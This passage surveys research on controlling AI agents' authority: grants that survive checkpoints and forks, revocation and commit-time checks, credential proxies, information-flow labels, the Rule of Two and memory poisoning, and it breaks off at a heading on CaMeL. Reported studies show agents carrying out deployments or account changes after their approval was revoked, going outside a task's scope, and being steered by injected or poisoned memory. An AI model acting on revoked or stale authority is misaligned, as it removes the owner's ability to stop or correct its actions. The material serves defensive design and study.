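Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, presents a system that applies the intersection rule to agents. Agent libOS runs each agent as a process with its own memory, tools, messages, budget and grants, and it treats the actions an agent can request separately from its authority. An agent can gain new actions by loading a set of instructions, writing a tool or returning to a checkpoint that included more tools. Zhang's rule is that none of these changes by itself widens the agent's authority:

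Δ⁺*A* ⇏ Δ⁺*C*<sup>ext</sup> and Δ⁺*A* ⇏ Δ⁺*M*.

Here *A* is the set of actions the model can see, *C*<sup>ext</sup> is the agent's authority over resources outside it or already in existence, *M* is its ceiling, and Δ⁺ means a widening. The crossed arrow means "does not imply". A restored agent may therefore still see a deploy tool after the developer revoked its permission to deploy. It can request a deployment, but Agent libOS will refuse.

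There are two narrow exceptions, both for new resources. An agent may get access to an object it creates. An operator can approve a package that gives the agent a fresh private workspace and access to the files in it.

Before an operation goes ahead, it has to pass six checks:

OpAdmit = live ∧ grant ∧ ceiling ∧ approval ∧ budget ∧ primitive.

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Live | The agent's process is active |
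| Grant | A current grant covers this operation on this resource |
| Ceiling | The operation is within the ceiling for the task, if there is one |
| Approval | A fixed policy or a person allows it |
| Budget | The agent has enough of its budget left |
| Primitive | The request goes through the specific function that controls access to the resource |

Passing one check can't make up for failing another. Clicking "approve" on a deployment doesn't restore a grant the developer has revoked, and a high ceiling doesn't supply a missing grant. Agent libOS keeps detailed records of past operations, but it never treats a record of an allowed operation as permission to repeat it. When an operation would send data out, a separate check uses the data's labels to determine whether the data may go to that destination.

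A grant specifies a resource and the rights to it, and can have an expiry date or a limited number of uses. An agent can pass on only the same rights or narrower ones to a child agent. Agent libOS converts file paths to a standard form before it compares them with a grant, so a different spelling of a path can't get around the check. If the operator changes the registration of a remote service, grants tied to the old registration stop working, which helps because a name may refer to something different after a move.

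Agent libOS repeats the checks immediately before it calls an outside service, because a grant may have changed since it prepared the request. It also does this when an agent has paused for a person's approval: after the reply, it returns to the original operation and checks that the agent, the resource, the request details and the ceiling are still the ones the person approved.

The ceiling applies only if the operator writes one. Otherwise, Agent libOS records the initial grants and uses them to limit what the agent can ask for, but the operator can later grant more. Agent libOS also tracks which file format each saved ceiling came from, because an empty list of outside effects means that the agent may cause none in the current format, but meant no restriction in the old one.

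### What happens to grants in a fork

An Agent libOS checkpoint covers an agent and its child agents. It contains their memory, tools, messages and position in the task, information about their grants, and actions that the model has requested but the system has not yet carried out. It leaves out background jobs in progress and the operator's settings for outside services. When an agent is restored, those settings come from the current environment, and the records of past approvals and external effects stay in place.

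When an operator forks an agent from a checkpoint, Agent libOS does the following:

- It gives the new processes new identities.
- It discards the pending actions, which could otherwise happen once in each copy.
- It compares the saved grants with those that the source agent has now, and removes any that someone has revoked or that have expired.
- It removes every grant with a limited number of uses, as well as any that newly overlap.
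- It creates a new ceiling for the fork that is no wider than the old one.
- It reserves the fork's budget from the current parent's budget, so forking doesn't create more to spend.

Removing all limited-use grants is stricter than the intersection rule requires. If a removed grant was unused, the user has to approve the same action again, but keeping it would leave the approval in both copies. Zhang gives this much detail only for forks, though he also states that an ordinary restore never brings back outdated authority.

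A crash can leave it unclear whether an agent has used a one-time grant. Agent libOS reserves the grant before calling the service. If it can establish that the call never began, it makes the grant available again. If it can't tell, it counts the grant as used and doesn't repeat the call. So at startup, it finds out what it can about unfinished calls before clearing old reservations.

### Test results and limits

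Zhang tested Agent libOS on 33 tasks, including attempts to gain access through new tools, forks and checkpoints. The test software followed fixed scripts, so the results don't depend on a model's judgement. Zhang ran the same scripts on three simpler designs and on versions of Agent libOS with one protection removed.

| System | Tasks that passed the safety check | Unauthorized effects |
|---|---|---|
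| Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Without approval checks on individual operations | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 |
| Without separation between agents' memory | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
| Without the reduction of grants in forks | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |
| Tools called directly | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Tools called after a confirmation | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |
| Tools allowed or blocked by category | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |

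The complete system also finished all 33 tasks and wrongly refused none of 119 permitted actions. Blocking tools by category wrongly refused 15 of 24 permitted actions.

The evidence for reducing grants in forks comes from a single task, where removing the protection led to one unauthorized effect. This confirms that the protection can prevent such an effect, but it doesn't show how often real agents would need it. The three simpler designs are also weak comparisons, because Zhang built them by leaving parts out and none of them is a real sandbox.

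In a separate test, a language model carried out 12 runs of longer tasks, including repairing code and issuing a refund through a website. In the code and refund tasks, a new instruction arrived after the system restarted. All 12 runs passed the checks on safety and on the finished work. Zhang used only one model and does not treat the results as an estimate of how often agents would cause harm elsewhere.

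Agent libOS runs inside an ordinary Python program and controls only the operations that pass through it, so it is not a kernel-grade sandbox. A tool server on the same machine, or a shell command that the operator has allowed, can do whatever the user's account can do. For example, Agent libOS has detailed rules for Git, but an agent with permission to run another program could use that program to run Git without those rules. Permission to run arbitrary programs can therefore restore much of the access that the intersection rule removed. When stronger protection is necessary, Zhang recommends running such programs in containers, virtual machines or other isolated environments.

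An attacker can also use prompt injection to persuade the agent to misuse any access it keeps after the restore. In the example with sets, the agent can't deploy anything, but it can still write harmful code to the workspace.

### Keeping credentials out of the saved image

The intersection rule works on grants because a harness can find a grant in its records and delete it. But a credential such as an access token works for anyone who has a copy. If the harness removes the agent's grant to deploy but the deployment token is still in the test server's memory, the agent may still be able to deploy by using the token directly.

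Other people can also get the credential from the saved image. The software that creates a container checkpoint should make it readable only by the machine's administrator, but Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API* warns that if the file is moved to another machine, its owner there can read all the saved memory. Encryption protects the file in storage and in transit, but restoring the agent still puts the credential back in memory.

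Keeping the credential out of the agent's environment entirely is safer. In Agent libOS, the operator sets up the addresses and credentials of outside services, and the model can choose only from a list of names. The checkpoint can then contain the name "staging" without the token for it.

A credential proxy does a similar job for programs in a sandbox. The program sends its request to the proxy without the real credential. The proxy identifies the agent, checks its current grants, adds the credential and forwards the request, then passes back the reply. After a restore, the program sends the same request, and the proxy applies the current grants and credential. If the developer has revoked access to staging, the proxy rejects the request, and the sandbox contains no copy of the credential.

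The proxy has to run outside the sandbox, or a snapshot would save its memory too. It also has to recognize the agent. If the agent identifies itself with a token, the token ends up in the checkpoint, so it should be valid only for one session and only at the proxy. The restored agent then gets a new one. While a grant lasts, an attacker who controls the agent can still send harmful requests through the proxy but can't take the real credential elsewhere.

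Some secrets will get into the saved state anyway. A service may include a new key in its reply, and the harness then writes that reply to the transcript. Programs may also create their own keys. Google Cloud tells developers to replace any encryption keys and certificates created before a snapshot. The agent in the running example already has a database password in its transcript.

Access to the snapshots needs limits too. In its guide to agent sandboxes, Google Cloud gives the sandbox's service account permission to read, create and delete the snapshot files. If untrusted code in the sandbox obtained that account's token, it could read old memory images, including those of other sandboxes that share the account and folder. Google also offers short-lived tokens that the machine's account issues for a specific storage path, which would let an operator give the sandbox's account less access.

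Searching every memory image and log for secrets is unreliable, since a program may encode a password or split it across several places. Replacing the password makes all the old copies useless. In the running example, the developer should change the database password before giving the agent access to the package registry, and supply the new one through a proxy.

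## When does a permission stop being valid during a run?

When the harness restores an agent, it has a clear point at which to compare old permissions with new ones, but it has no such point when a permission changes during a run. In the running example, the developer revokes the staging credential while the agent is still working. By then the agent may have read the approval, built the deployment and queued it. Whether the revocation stops the deployment depends on when the system last checks the permission, what that check compares, and whether the system can still stop a request that has already been sent.

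### The gap between checking and using

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts as if it were still true. For example, a program confirms that a user may write to a file, someone replaces the file with a link to a protected one, and the program writes to the protected file. The gap between check and use can be long for an agent, because the model may take several turns to prepare an action after it reads the approval, and a harness may hold the request for minutes until a person answers.

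Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study this problem in language-model agents. Their benchmark has 66 tasks in which a file or a service's reply can change after the agent has checked it. Combining three defences (rewriting the prompt, monitoring the checked state and merging tools) reduced the share of runs with this weakness only from 12 to 8 per cent. A 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found just one other paper devoted to the problem, on web pages that change between a browser agent's plan and its action.

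Both papers concern changes to the thing the agent acts on, but a permission can change while that thing stays the same. In an example from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), an agent prepares a deployment, and the owner then revokes its only approval. The files and the target are unchanged, so a check of their versions passes. The service deploys against the owner's policy and reports success.

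Such failures may not show up in test scores. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, and withdrew the agent's permission just before it was due to change the customer's account. Four of the five models tested made the change anyway in all three tasks. They received full credit every time because the benchmark checks only the final state of the database.

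The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes other ways that access can continue after the reason for granting it no longer holds. A child agent can keep running after its parent has changed the plan, and a stored result can remain after access to its source has ended.

### When the agent itself changes

A grant can also become outdated because the agent has changed. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that a user authorized to diagnose a failing test. The agent later saves untrusted tool output as a rule for future work, or replaces the local test routine with one that contacts a remote service. It still holds the original grant, but the user never evaluated it in its changed form. Zhang and Zhang use the term "authorization continuity" for the problem of deciding when a grant remains valid after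 such changes.

In this model, each grant has two fixed limits. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change after which the grant stays valid. If any other kind occurs, a monitor outside the agent's control suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is harmless. The ceiling, *B*, is the set of all effects the grant can ever allow.

Zhang and Zhang group the changes that matter into six overlapping classes:

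| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the agent | A different model, new instructions, an update to long-term memory | Continue only if the envelope covers the change |
| Capability | A new tool, network access or credential | Recalculate the active authority, or ask for a new grant |
| Delegation | A new child agent | Give the child less authority and tie it to its subtask |
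| Task phase | A move from testing code to deploying it | Use separate authority for each phase |
| Trust | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction | Track the source and review high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | A different sandbox, approval policy or log | Stop, and require an update from outside the agent |

Opening the package registry is a capability change, and swapping the sandbox is an enforcement change. A change of phase is easy to miss, because an agent can go from testing to deploying with the same model, tools and settings. A system would not detect it if it cancelled a grant only when the list of tools changed. Cancelling the grant whenever any byte of the agent's state changes would catch the change of phase, but would also stop the agent over harmless changes.

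Within the ceiling, the agent's active authority can rise and fall. At each step *t*, the runtime proposes an authority and the monitor applies the intersection rule to it:

*P*<sub>*t*</sub> = *P*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>prop</sup> ∩ *B*.

Suppose the developer sets a ceiling of reading, editing, testing and package downloads, and the agent starts without downloads. When the agent finds it needs the newer library, the runtime proposes adding downloads and deployment. Intersecting the proposal with the ceiling removes deployment, which only a new grant from the developer can allow. Dropping a permission is always possible, but adding one within the ceiling, such as downloads, requires evidence of a kind that the grant specified in advance.

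The agent can often produce that evidence itself, for instance by passing tests. An attacker who controls the agent might earn every permission under the ceiling, so the ceiling is the only firm guarantee. A tighter guarantee needs a condition the agent can't satisfy alone, such as a person's signature. Zhang and Zhang also suggest dropping permissions the agent hasn't used for a while, because otherwise its authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there.

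They prove that, whatever changes the agent goes through, every protected effect falls within a ceiling that the user issued. The proof assumes that:

- every protected effect goes through the monitor;
- the request that the monitor checks covers everything the action will actually do;
- all active authority, including any that the agent passes to child agents, is within a user-issued ceiling;
- the agent can't control the monitor.

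For any action *a* that the monitor admits in state *S*<sub>*t*</sub>, this gives

Eff(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P*<sub>*t*</sub> ⊆ *B*,

where Eff is the set of effects that the action has and Req is the set that the monitor checked.

The guarantee fails if the monitor's information is incomplete. Suppose the harness loads a new network tool without reporting it to the monitor. The agent then runs the tests with a setting that sends their output to a remote server. The monitor receives only a request to run tests, which the grant allows, so it approves each run and the output leaves the system.

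The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the user would accept the changed agent, that an action serves the user's purpose, or that information stays where it belongs. An agent could read a secret under one grant and send it in a message under another, while both effects stay within their ceilings. The user still has to choose the ceiling, and if it allows everything, the theorem guarantees nothing useful. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often grants become outdated in practice, or how often an envelope would interrupt harmless work.

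### Checking at the moment of the effect

A ceiling doesn't stop a deployment that the developer allowed yesterday and revoked a minute ago. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which places the check at the last point where the system can still withhold the effect. At that point, at least one complete, current justification must cover the exact action. A justification has up to five parts:

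| Part | What must be true when the effect happens |
|---|---|
| Grant | An approval from someone entitled to give it is still in force |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold, such as the contents of a script |
| Dependencies | Any steps that had to come first are complete |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action in its target, operation and content |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this branch of the work |

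All the parts must come from the same justification. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent is trying to update a ticket. An approver gave approval 3 when the ticket was at version 7. The ticket then moved to version 8, and someone gave approval 4 for that version but later revoked it. Approval 3 is still in force.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it still in force? | Yes | No |
| Does it match the current ticket, version 8? | No | Yes |

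A system that checks each row separately finds a "yes" in both and allows the update, although no approval in force covers a change to version 8. That check lets each part hold in a different justification (∀ part ∃ *J*), whereas commit-time authorization requires a single justification in which every part holds (∃ *J* ∀ part). Each service signs its claim together with an identifier for the justification, so the system can detect a mixture of claims from approvals 3 and 4. If approval 4 were still in force, it would be enough by itself, even though approval 3 is outdated. Santos-Grueiro constructed these mixed cases for testing and doesn't report any from real products.

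A program called CommitGate checks for a complete justification before the request reaches the service. The owner could still revoke the approval after this check, so the service checks again in the same indivisible step as the write, for example under a database lock.

This is harder when one service holds the approvals and another holds the data. The approval service then issues a reservation, which covers one exact action, works once and soon expires. The data service uses up the reservation as it writes. Revoking the approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued. In one test with a simulated clock, a reservation issued at tick 10 and set to expire at tick 12 still worked after the owner revoked the approval at tick 11.

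The developer's staging service could check the grant in the same step as the deployment. If it can't, a credential proxy can check just before it forwards the request, but a revocation after that point would come too late to stop the deployment.

Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories, all for problems since fixed, in which an agent product took an action that its approval didn't cover. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, and Cursor and Claude Code account for two each. In five cases, the product relied on an approval after something had changed. For instance, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it, and carried out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. In the other twelve, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the product did something the user hadn't approved. For example, a Claude Code user could approve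 a plugin at one fixed version and get the latest code from a branch with the same name. Checking more often wouldn't prevent this second type of failure unless the check compared the approved action with the one about to run. Because most of the advisories concern one product, they can't show how common either type is.

In a test with the coding-agent software OpenHands, agents had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it to production. In some runs the owner revoked the approval without notice after the agent had read it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 12 such runs with a service that checked only the version of the code, and the service applied all 12 revoked writes. A service that also checked the grant at the moment of publication applied none of them, and it accepted all 12 publications whose approval was still in force. This difference follows from what each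 service checks. The agents' behavior after a refusal was less predictable. In 11 of 12 runs they published to staging instead, which their instructions named as a separately approved fallback, and in the other run they stopped. Two smaller models rarely got as far as publishing.

### What agents do when a permission disappears

The service's check would matter less if agents reliably noticed a revocation and stopped. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using 18 tasks and two changes to each. The instructions told the agent to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The agent received no signal, received a factual notice, or could query a status tool. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority when the service did nothing to prevent it.

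| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The totals for Fable 5 are lower because Anthropic's API refused some of its requests under a policy on cyber-security.

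Without a signal, the agents could not discover a withdrawn approval. But their ordinary reading tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and every model still went ahead in more than half of those cases that it answered. The status tool helped only if the agent used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol queried it after the change in 34 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 12 and Qwen in none. Most of Qwen's failures in the notice condition happened because it sent the write together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive.

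A harness should therefore notify the agent as soon as a permission changes. The service still needs to check the permission, because the owner may revoke it after the agent's last turn. In LangChain, a widely used agent framework, the model requests a write, a person approves it, and the framework carries it out without calling the model again. Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the ticket between the request and the write in 23 runs. LangChain made all 28 writes that lacked valid authority, and an added check blocked all 28 in matching runs.

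### Permissions that end with a subtask

Revocation also depends on someone remembering to do it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that revokes a temporary permission when the subtask it was granted for ends. Before the run, someone writes a contract that lists the agent's initial permissions, the extra ones it may request, the events that end them, and anything it must never do.

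In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to another:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test file and the test command.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. It requests the second file, which the contract makes available on request. PORTICO issues handles, which are references that work only for that file, for particular operations and until the subtask ends.
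4. The agent reads and edits the second file through the handles.
5. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the options the agent sees.
6. The agent tries an old handle, and PORTICO refuses.

Only trusted events, such as a test that PORTICO launched or a person's decision, can end or renew a permission. If the agent writes that it has finished the subtask, the permission doesn't change. After the permission ends, the agent may still remember the file's name and contents, but it can't open the file again without a new grant.

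Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both finished the work in all 10 runs. When the agent later tried to reread the file, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it. In six scripted cases, the agent used an old handle to attempt a forbidden write. PORTICO blocked all six attempts and the other version allowed them. These tests show that the mechanism works, but not how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission.

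In the running example, the contract could end the permission to deploy as soon as the staging test passes, so the developer wouldn't have to remember to revoke it. But PORTICO handled one request at a time in these tests. If several calls run at once, the system has to recheck each handle immediately before the call takes effect. Otherwise, a call that began before the permission ended can still go through.

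### Child agents and calls in progress

Revoking a task often doesn't stop calls that are already pending. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers ask whether it stops these calls as well as later ones. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that the approval, cancel and timeout controls of six agent frameworks could let an action go ahead after the user believed it had stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes child agents that keep running unnoticed after someone terminates their supervisor.

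In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain why an agent's work can continue after the usual signs of a successful stop. Suppose an agent queues a job and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator cancels the agent, receives an acknowledgement, revokes its token and sees its process exit. But the job is still in the queue, so a remote worker can still act on the reservation. Shutting down the worker would go too far if it is also doing work under a second, independent permission.

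Their procedure has four main steps:

1. The system that issues permissions retires the old one in a single lasting step, called the cut. Nobody can create or extend authority under it afterwards.
2. Each service that can cause a protected effect installs a fence, which rejects any later request that relies on the retired permission.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before its fence, and the system accounts for every remaining job, timer, credential and message.
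4. Work with an independent permission can continue, but only after the system explicitly switches it to that permission for the same operation.

The fence is necessary because a job the agent scheduled before the cut already has its authority. Zhu and Wang tested this with a worker process that had scheduled an action and then received a cancel request. Cancellation alone let the action through in both runs, and the cut alone let it through in its only run. The cut and the fence together blocked it in both runs and also after a restart.

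Two services can each report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. Chandy and Lamport use markers to account for such messages in a snapshot. Zhu and Wang give every message sent a unique identity and require one recorded outcome for each.

The procedure ends with one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the retired permission can no longer cause a new protected effect, "not quiescent" means that something is still active, and "indeterminate" means that evidence is missing. Waiting longer does not make up for missing evidence. If an outside service can neither list its pending work nor block it, the verdict remains indeterminate. This may be common, since many services were not built to report pending work. The tests used simulated effects and no real outside services.

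Quiescence also doesn't undo anything done before the fences were in place. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design, recommends recording how long a revocation took to spread and which actions finished in the meantime, so a person can deal with those actions.

To decide which work may continue after a permission is revoked, the system needs a history of who granted what. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has scheduled a data export before the organization revokes its manager's permission. The export must not go ahead if the agent's own permission came only through the manager, but it may if the organization had also authorized the agent directly. Before the revocation, the agent can do the same things in both cases, so a list of current permissions can't distinguish them.

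Choi and colleagues prove that with *N* agents below the organization, at least 2<sup>*N*(*N*−1)/2</sup> distinct authorization states can look the same in this way. For five agents, that is at least 1,024 states.

Four open models each judged 16 pairs of similar cases, and a pair counted only if the model got both cases right. With only a short summary of events, the models got between 0 and 2 pairs right. When a trusted system also supplied the current decision, they got 15 or 16. The summaries could leave out the deciding fact, so the poor results don't show bad reasoning. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history and none from summaries that were identical within each pair. Since harnesses also summarize long conversations, they should keep the record of granted permissions outside the agent's context.

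A system also has to enforce the decision. In another test, a Qwen model attempted eight unauthorized actions in each of two sets of runs. All eight took effect when the decision was only advice, and none did when a gate enforced it.

### Does constant rechecking stall the work?

Confirming an agent's authority before every effect adds little computing time, although the main objection to these designs is that such checks would keep the agent from getting much done. CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer per admission than a simpler check of the same evidence. The complete procedure, including the reservation and the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate accounted for less than one on average. Khan's external gate added about 1 millisecond per write and refused no legitimate writes in its benchmark runs. A model usually takes much longer than any of this to write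 its next reply.

The service can automatically check whether an approval is still in force, without asking the user again. Users store standing approvals partly because asking them before every action would be far slower.

The objection is stronger when it is that ending permissions can stop agents from finishing their tasks. On coding tasks that required temporary access to extra files, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. On real code repositories, they completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 with the version without revocation. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave the agent no way to renew it, and some agents didn't ask for a new grant. But about 8 per cent of runs with the fixed list went outside the task's scope, while none did with PORTICO.

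Checks can also block work when several agents share a resource. Santos-Grueiro had 16 workers write to the same record with reservations that lasted 10 seconds. Only one in 16 writes succeeded, because the first write changed the record's version and made the other approvals outdated. When the workers wrote to different records, every write succeeded. With reservations of 100 milliseconds, almost all of these writes failed in one setup, where requests took too long to arrive, but over 95 per cent succeeded in a faster one.

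Many of these refusals depend on how the policy defines an approval's conditions. If an approval depends on the whole ticket, it becomes invalid when any field changes, even one the agent never read. In one test, checks that covered everything in a service refused all nine harmless actions, while checks limited to the facts relevant to each action allowed all nine. Both refused every unauthorized action.

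A refusal disrupts a run less if the agent can find a permitted way to continue. In the service study, each model had 42 protected runs in which it could regain its authority, for instance by rereading a record that had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered in 30 of them, Gemma in 27, Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable 5 recovered in all 29 that its provider didn't refuse. When CommitGate refuses an action, it distinguishes missing evidence from outdated evidence, so the harness can prompt the agent either to obtain an approval or to refresh what it has read.

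## Can what an agent has read cross a boundary?

Even if the developer in the running example sets every permission correctly, the database password can leak, because the agent still has what it read offline when it gains access to the package registry. An instruction from a stranger can also stay in the agent's context until the agent receives the staging credential, which it could then use to follow the instruction.

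Permissions determine what an agent may do now but don't record what it has learned or from whom. A system that controls data flow has to keep that record and check it each time the agent sends something or takes an action.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a service program written by someone else. An operating system could already stop the service from reading the customer's other files. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing on the data it needs for its work. Lampson notes that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas wrong results at least leave the customer with evidence.

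The first leak on Lampson's list is memory. A service that stores its input can give the data to its owner when the owner later calls it. A confined program must therefore be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. Saving an agent's state deliberately breaks this rule, because a checkpoint is meant to keep what the agent has gathered.

If a confined program has no memory, forbidding it to call any other program would be enough to prevent leaks. Lampson considered this impractical, because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. Under an alternative rule called transitivity, a confined program may call programs that the customer trusts not to leak, and any other program it calls must also be confined. For an agent, this rule covers child agents and tool servers, and it ought to cover a later session that receives the agent's notes.

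Some leaks use a channel that has to exist. The service's owner must receive a bill, and the service could encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and the customer has to determine the bill to remove it completely. The package registry is a similar channel because the agent must name the package it wants, and whoever runs the registry sees that name. These names can reveal something about the agent's context if the agent can request any name, but not if the developer fixes the list of packages and versions beforehand.

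Lampson also describes covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the load a program puts on a shared machine. Blocking them can take a lot of resources. If the customer can accept a small leak, limiting how much they can carry takes fewer.

### Changing a label during use

Lampson's customer has one kind of private data. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a model for military computers that held secrets at several levels. A program in their model can't read data above its own level. It also can't write to a lower level, because it could then copy a secret into a public file.

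Both rules compare labels, so a badly timed change of label can defeat them. Suppose a program reads a secret file and an administrator then lowers the program's level to public. The program can now write the secret to a public file without breaking either rule. The tranquility principle prevents this. Its strong form forbids any change of label while the system is running, and its weak form allows only changes that don't violate the policy.

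Opening the package registry is this kind of change, even though the developer doesn't relabel any data. Output from the sandbox used to stay on a private machine and can now reach the public. Under strong tranquility, the developer would have to decide before the run whether the agent may use the registry, and an agent allowed to use it could not read the private file. Weak tranquility lets the developer open the registry later if the agent's state contains nothing too secret to send there. The weak form is more realistic because an agent's needs become clear only as it works, but it requires the system to track what the state contains.

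A high-water mark is one way to track how secret the things a program has read are. The program's label starts low, rises to the level of the most secret thing it has read, and doesn't come down again. Kenneth Biba's work on integrity in the 1970s includes a similar rule for trust, in which a program's label falls to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read.

The system also has to recheck whatever the program opened before its label changed. If an agent connects to a public server and then reads the configuration file, its label rises but the connection stays open. A system that checks only new connections would let the agent send the password out through the old one.

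### The rule for combining labels

When a system combines two pieces of data, the result takes the higher secrecy and the lower trust:

secrecy(*x* + *y*) = max(secrecy(*x*), secrecy(*y*))

trust(*x* + *y*) = min(trust(*x*), trust(*y*)).

Labels can also be sets of people. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read a text made from both. A label for trust lists everyone who could have written to the data, so the combined label includes all the possible writers of either document.

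Applied to the running example, the rule gives the following labels:

| In the agent's context | Who may receive it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's instructions | Anyone | Trusted |
| The bug report and strangers' comments | Anyone | Untrusted |
| The private configuration file | The developer's team | Trusted |
| Everything together | The developer's team | Untrusted |

The combined context is more restricted than any single item in it. Costa and colleagues check two policies against such labels before each tool call. The first allows a call that sends data out only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. The second allows a call with important consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. In the running example, the first policy blocks requests to the registry because the context includes the private file, and the second blocks the deployment because the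 context includes strangers' comments.

Each policy is useful without the other. With the secrecy check alone, a stranger's comment could still trigger a deployment, but it couldn't make the agent send the password to someone outside the team. With the trust check alone, the agent could send private data out only while its context contained nothing untrusted, and Costa and colleagues assume that the user intended anything sent under that condition.

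The labels also apply to everything the model writes afterwards, because the system can't determine exactly which parts of the context influenced a reply. The agent's fix to the code is therefore labeled private and untrusted, even if it changes one line that has nothing to do with the password or the comments.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule that needs no labels on individual pieces of data. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

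- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

This extends Willison's "lethal trifecta" from leaks to harmful actions. If a task needs all three properties, the agent can start a new session with a fresh context window. If it doesn't start one, it shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to approve what it does.

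In the running example, the agent has all three properties once the registry opens. The developer can then approve the agent's outgoing requests or start a new session that lacks either the first or the second property.

Meta also allows some changes within a session. For example, an agent could browse the internet without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate and gain access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way. A stranger's instruction may still be in the context when the agent reaches the private data, but the agent can no longer send anything out. The running example goes in the unsafe direction because the agent gains the ability to communicate after reading both the comments and the password.

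### Does a summary defeat the fresh start?

A fresh context window removes the old conversation, but the agent may still have notes, long-term memory and files. If the old agent writes a summary for the new session, the summary might include the database password, because the test server needs it. It might also include a stranger's suggestion to run a setup script from an unfamiliar address, reworded as the next step of the agent's own plan.

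This summary is both private and untrusted under the rule for combining labels, because the old agent wrote it with everything in its context. A new session that loads the summary and can use the registry has all three properties again. The summary may even be more dangerous than the original comment, because nothing in it distinguishes the stranger's suggestion from the agent's own conclusions. The new agent might have treated the suggestion with suspicion if it had seen it in the bug report under a stranger's name.

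Recent studies confirm that a fresh context is not enough to block what an agent has read if its memory carries over. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems, starting every session with an empty context plus whatever the system retrieved. Harmful content stored in memory still affected later sessions in all five. The content also spread into new entries, so deleting the original entry may not remove it. The effect was weaker, and in one system disappeared, when the memory already held a long history of harmless conversations.

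*Hidden in Memory* (2026), which also covers commercial assistants, reports that outside content led them to store false memories about the user and to rely on these after the original text had gone. *MemSecBench* (2026) found that every combination of harness and model it tested was susceptible, and describes how a temporary instruction can lose its time limit in storage and become a lasting rule. Ding and colleagues point out that filtering the current prompt doesn't repair such damage, because it is already in the stored state. They argue that whenever a system summarizes or reorganizes a memory, it should preserve a record of the memory's source and of the users and tasks it may serve.

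The new session can still start with some information from the old one, but what can cross depends on which property it gives up. If it gives up private data, the harness can search the summary for the password, and the developer can change the password in case the search misses a copy. Less distinctive secrets, such as a customer's name or the design of an unreleased product, are harder to find. But if the new session is supposed to be free of untrusted input, searching the summary won't help much, since any sentence in it could reflect what a stranger wrote.

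For registry access, it is therefore easier to leave the private data behind and keep treating the agent as untrusted. The new session will read content from strangers anyway, since it will read packages and their documentation. A person should, however, approve adding the staging credential for the deployment, because it gives access to a sensitive system and would bring back the third property.

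If the new session must exclude strangers' influence, it can safely receive only what existed before the agent read their comments, or what a person has written or carefully checked. That includes the original task and the unmodified code, but not the old agent's diagnosis, which may have taken hours to produce.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

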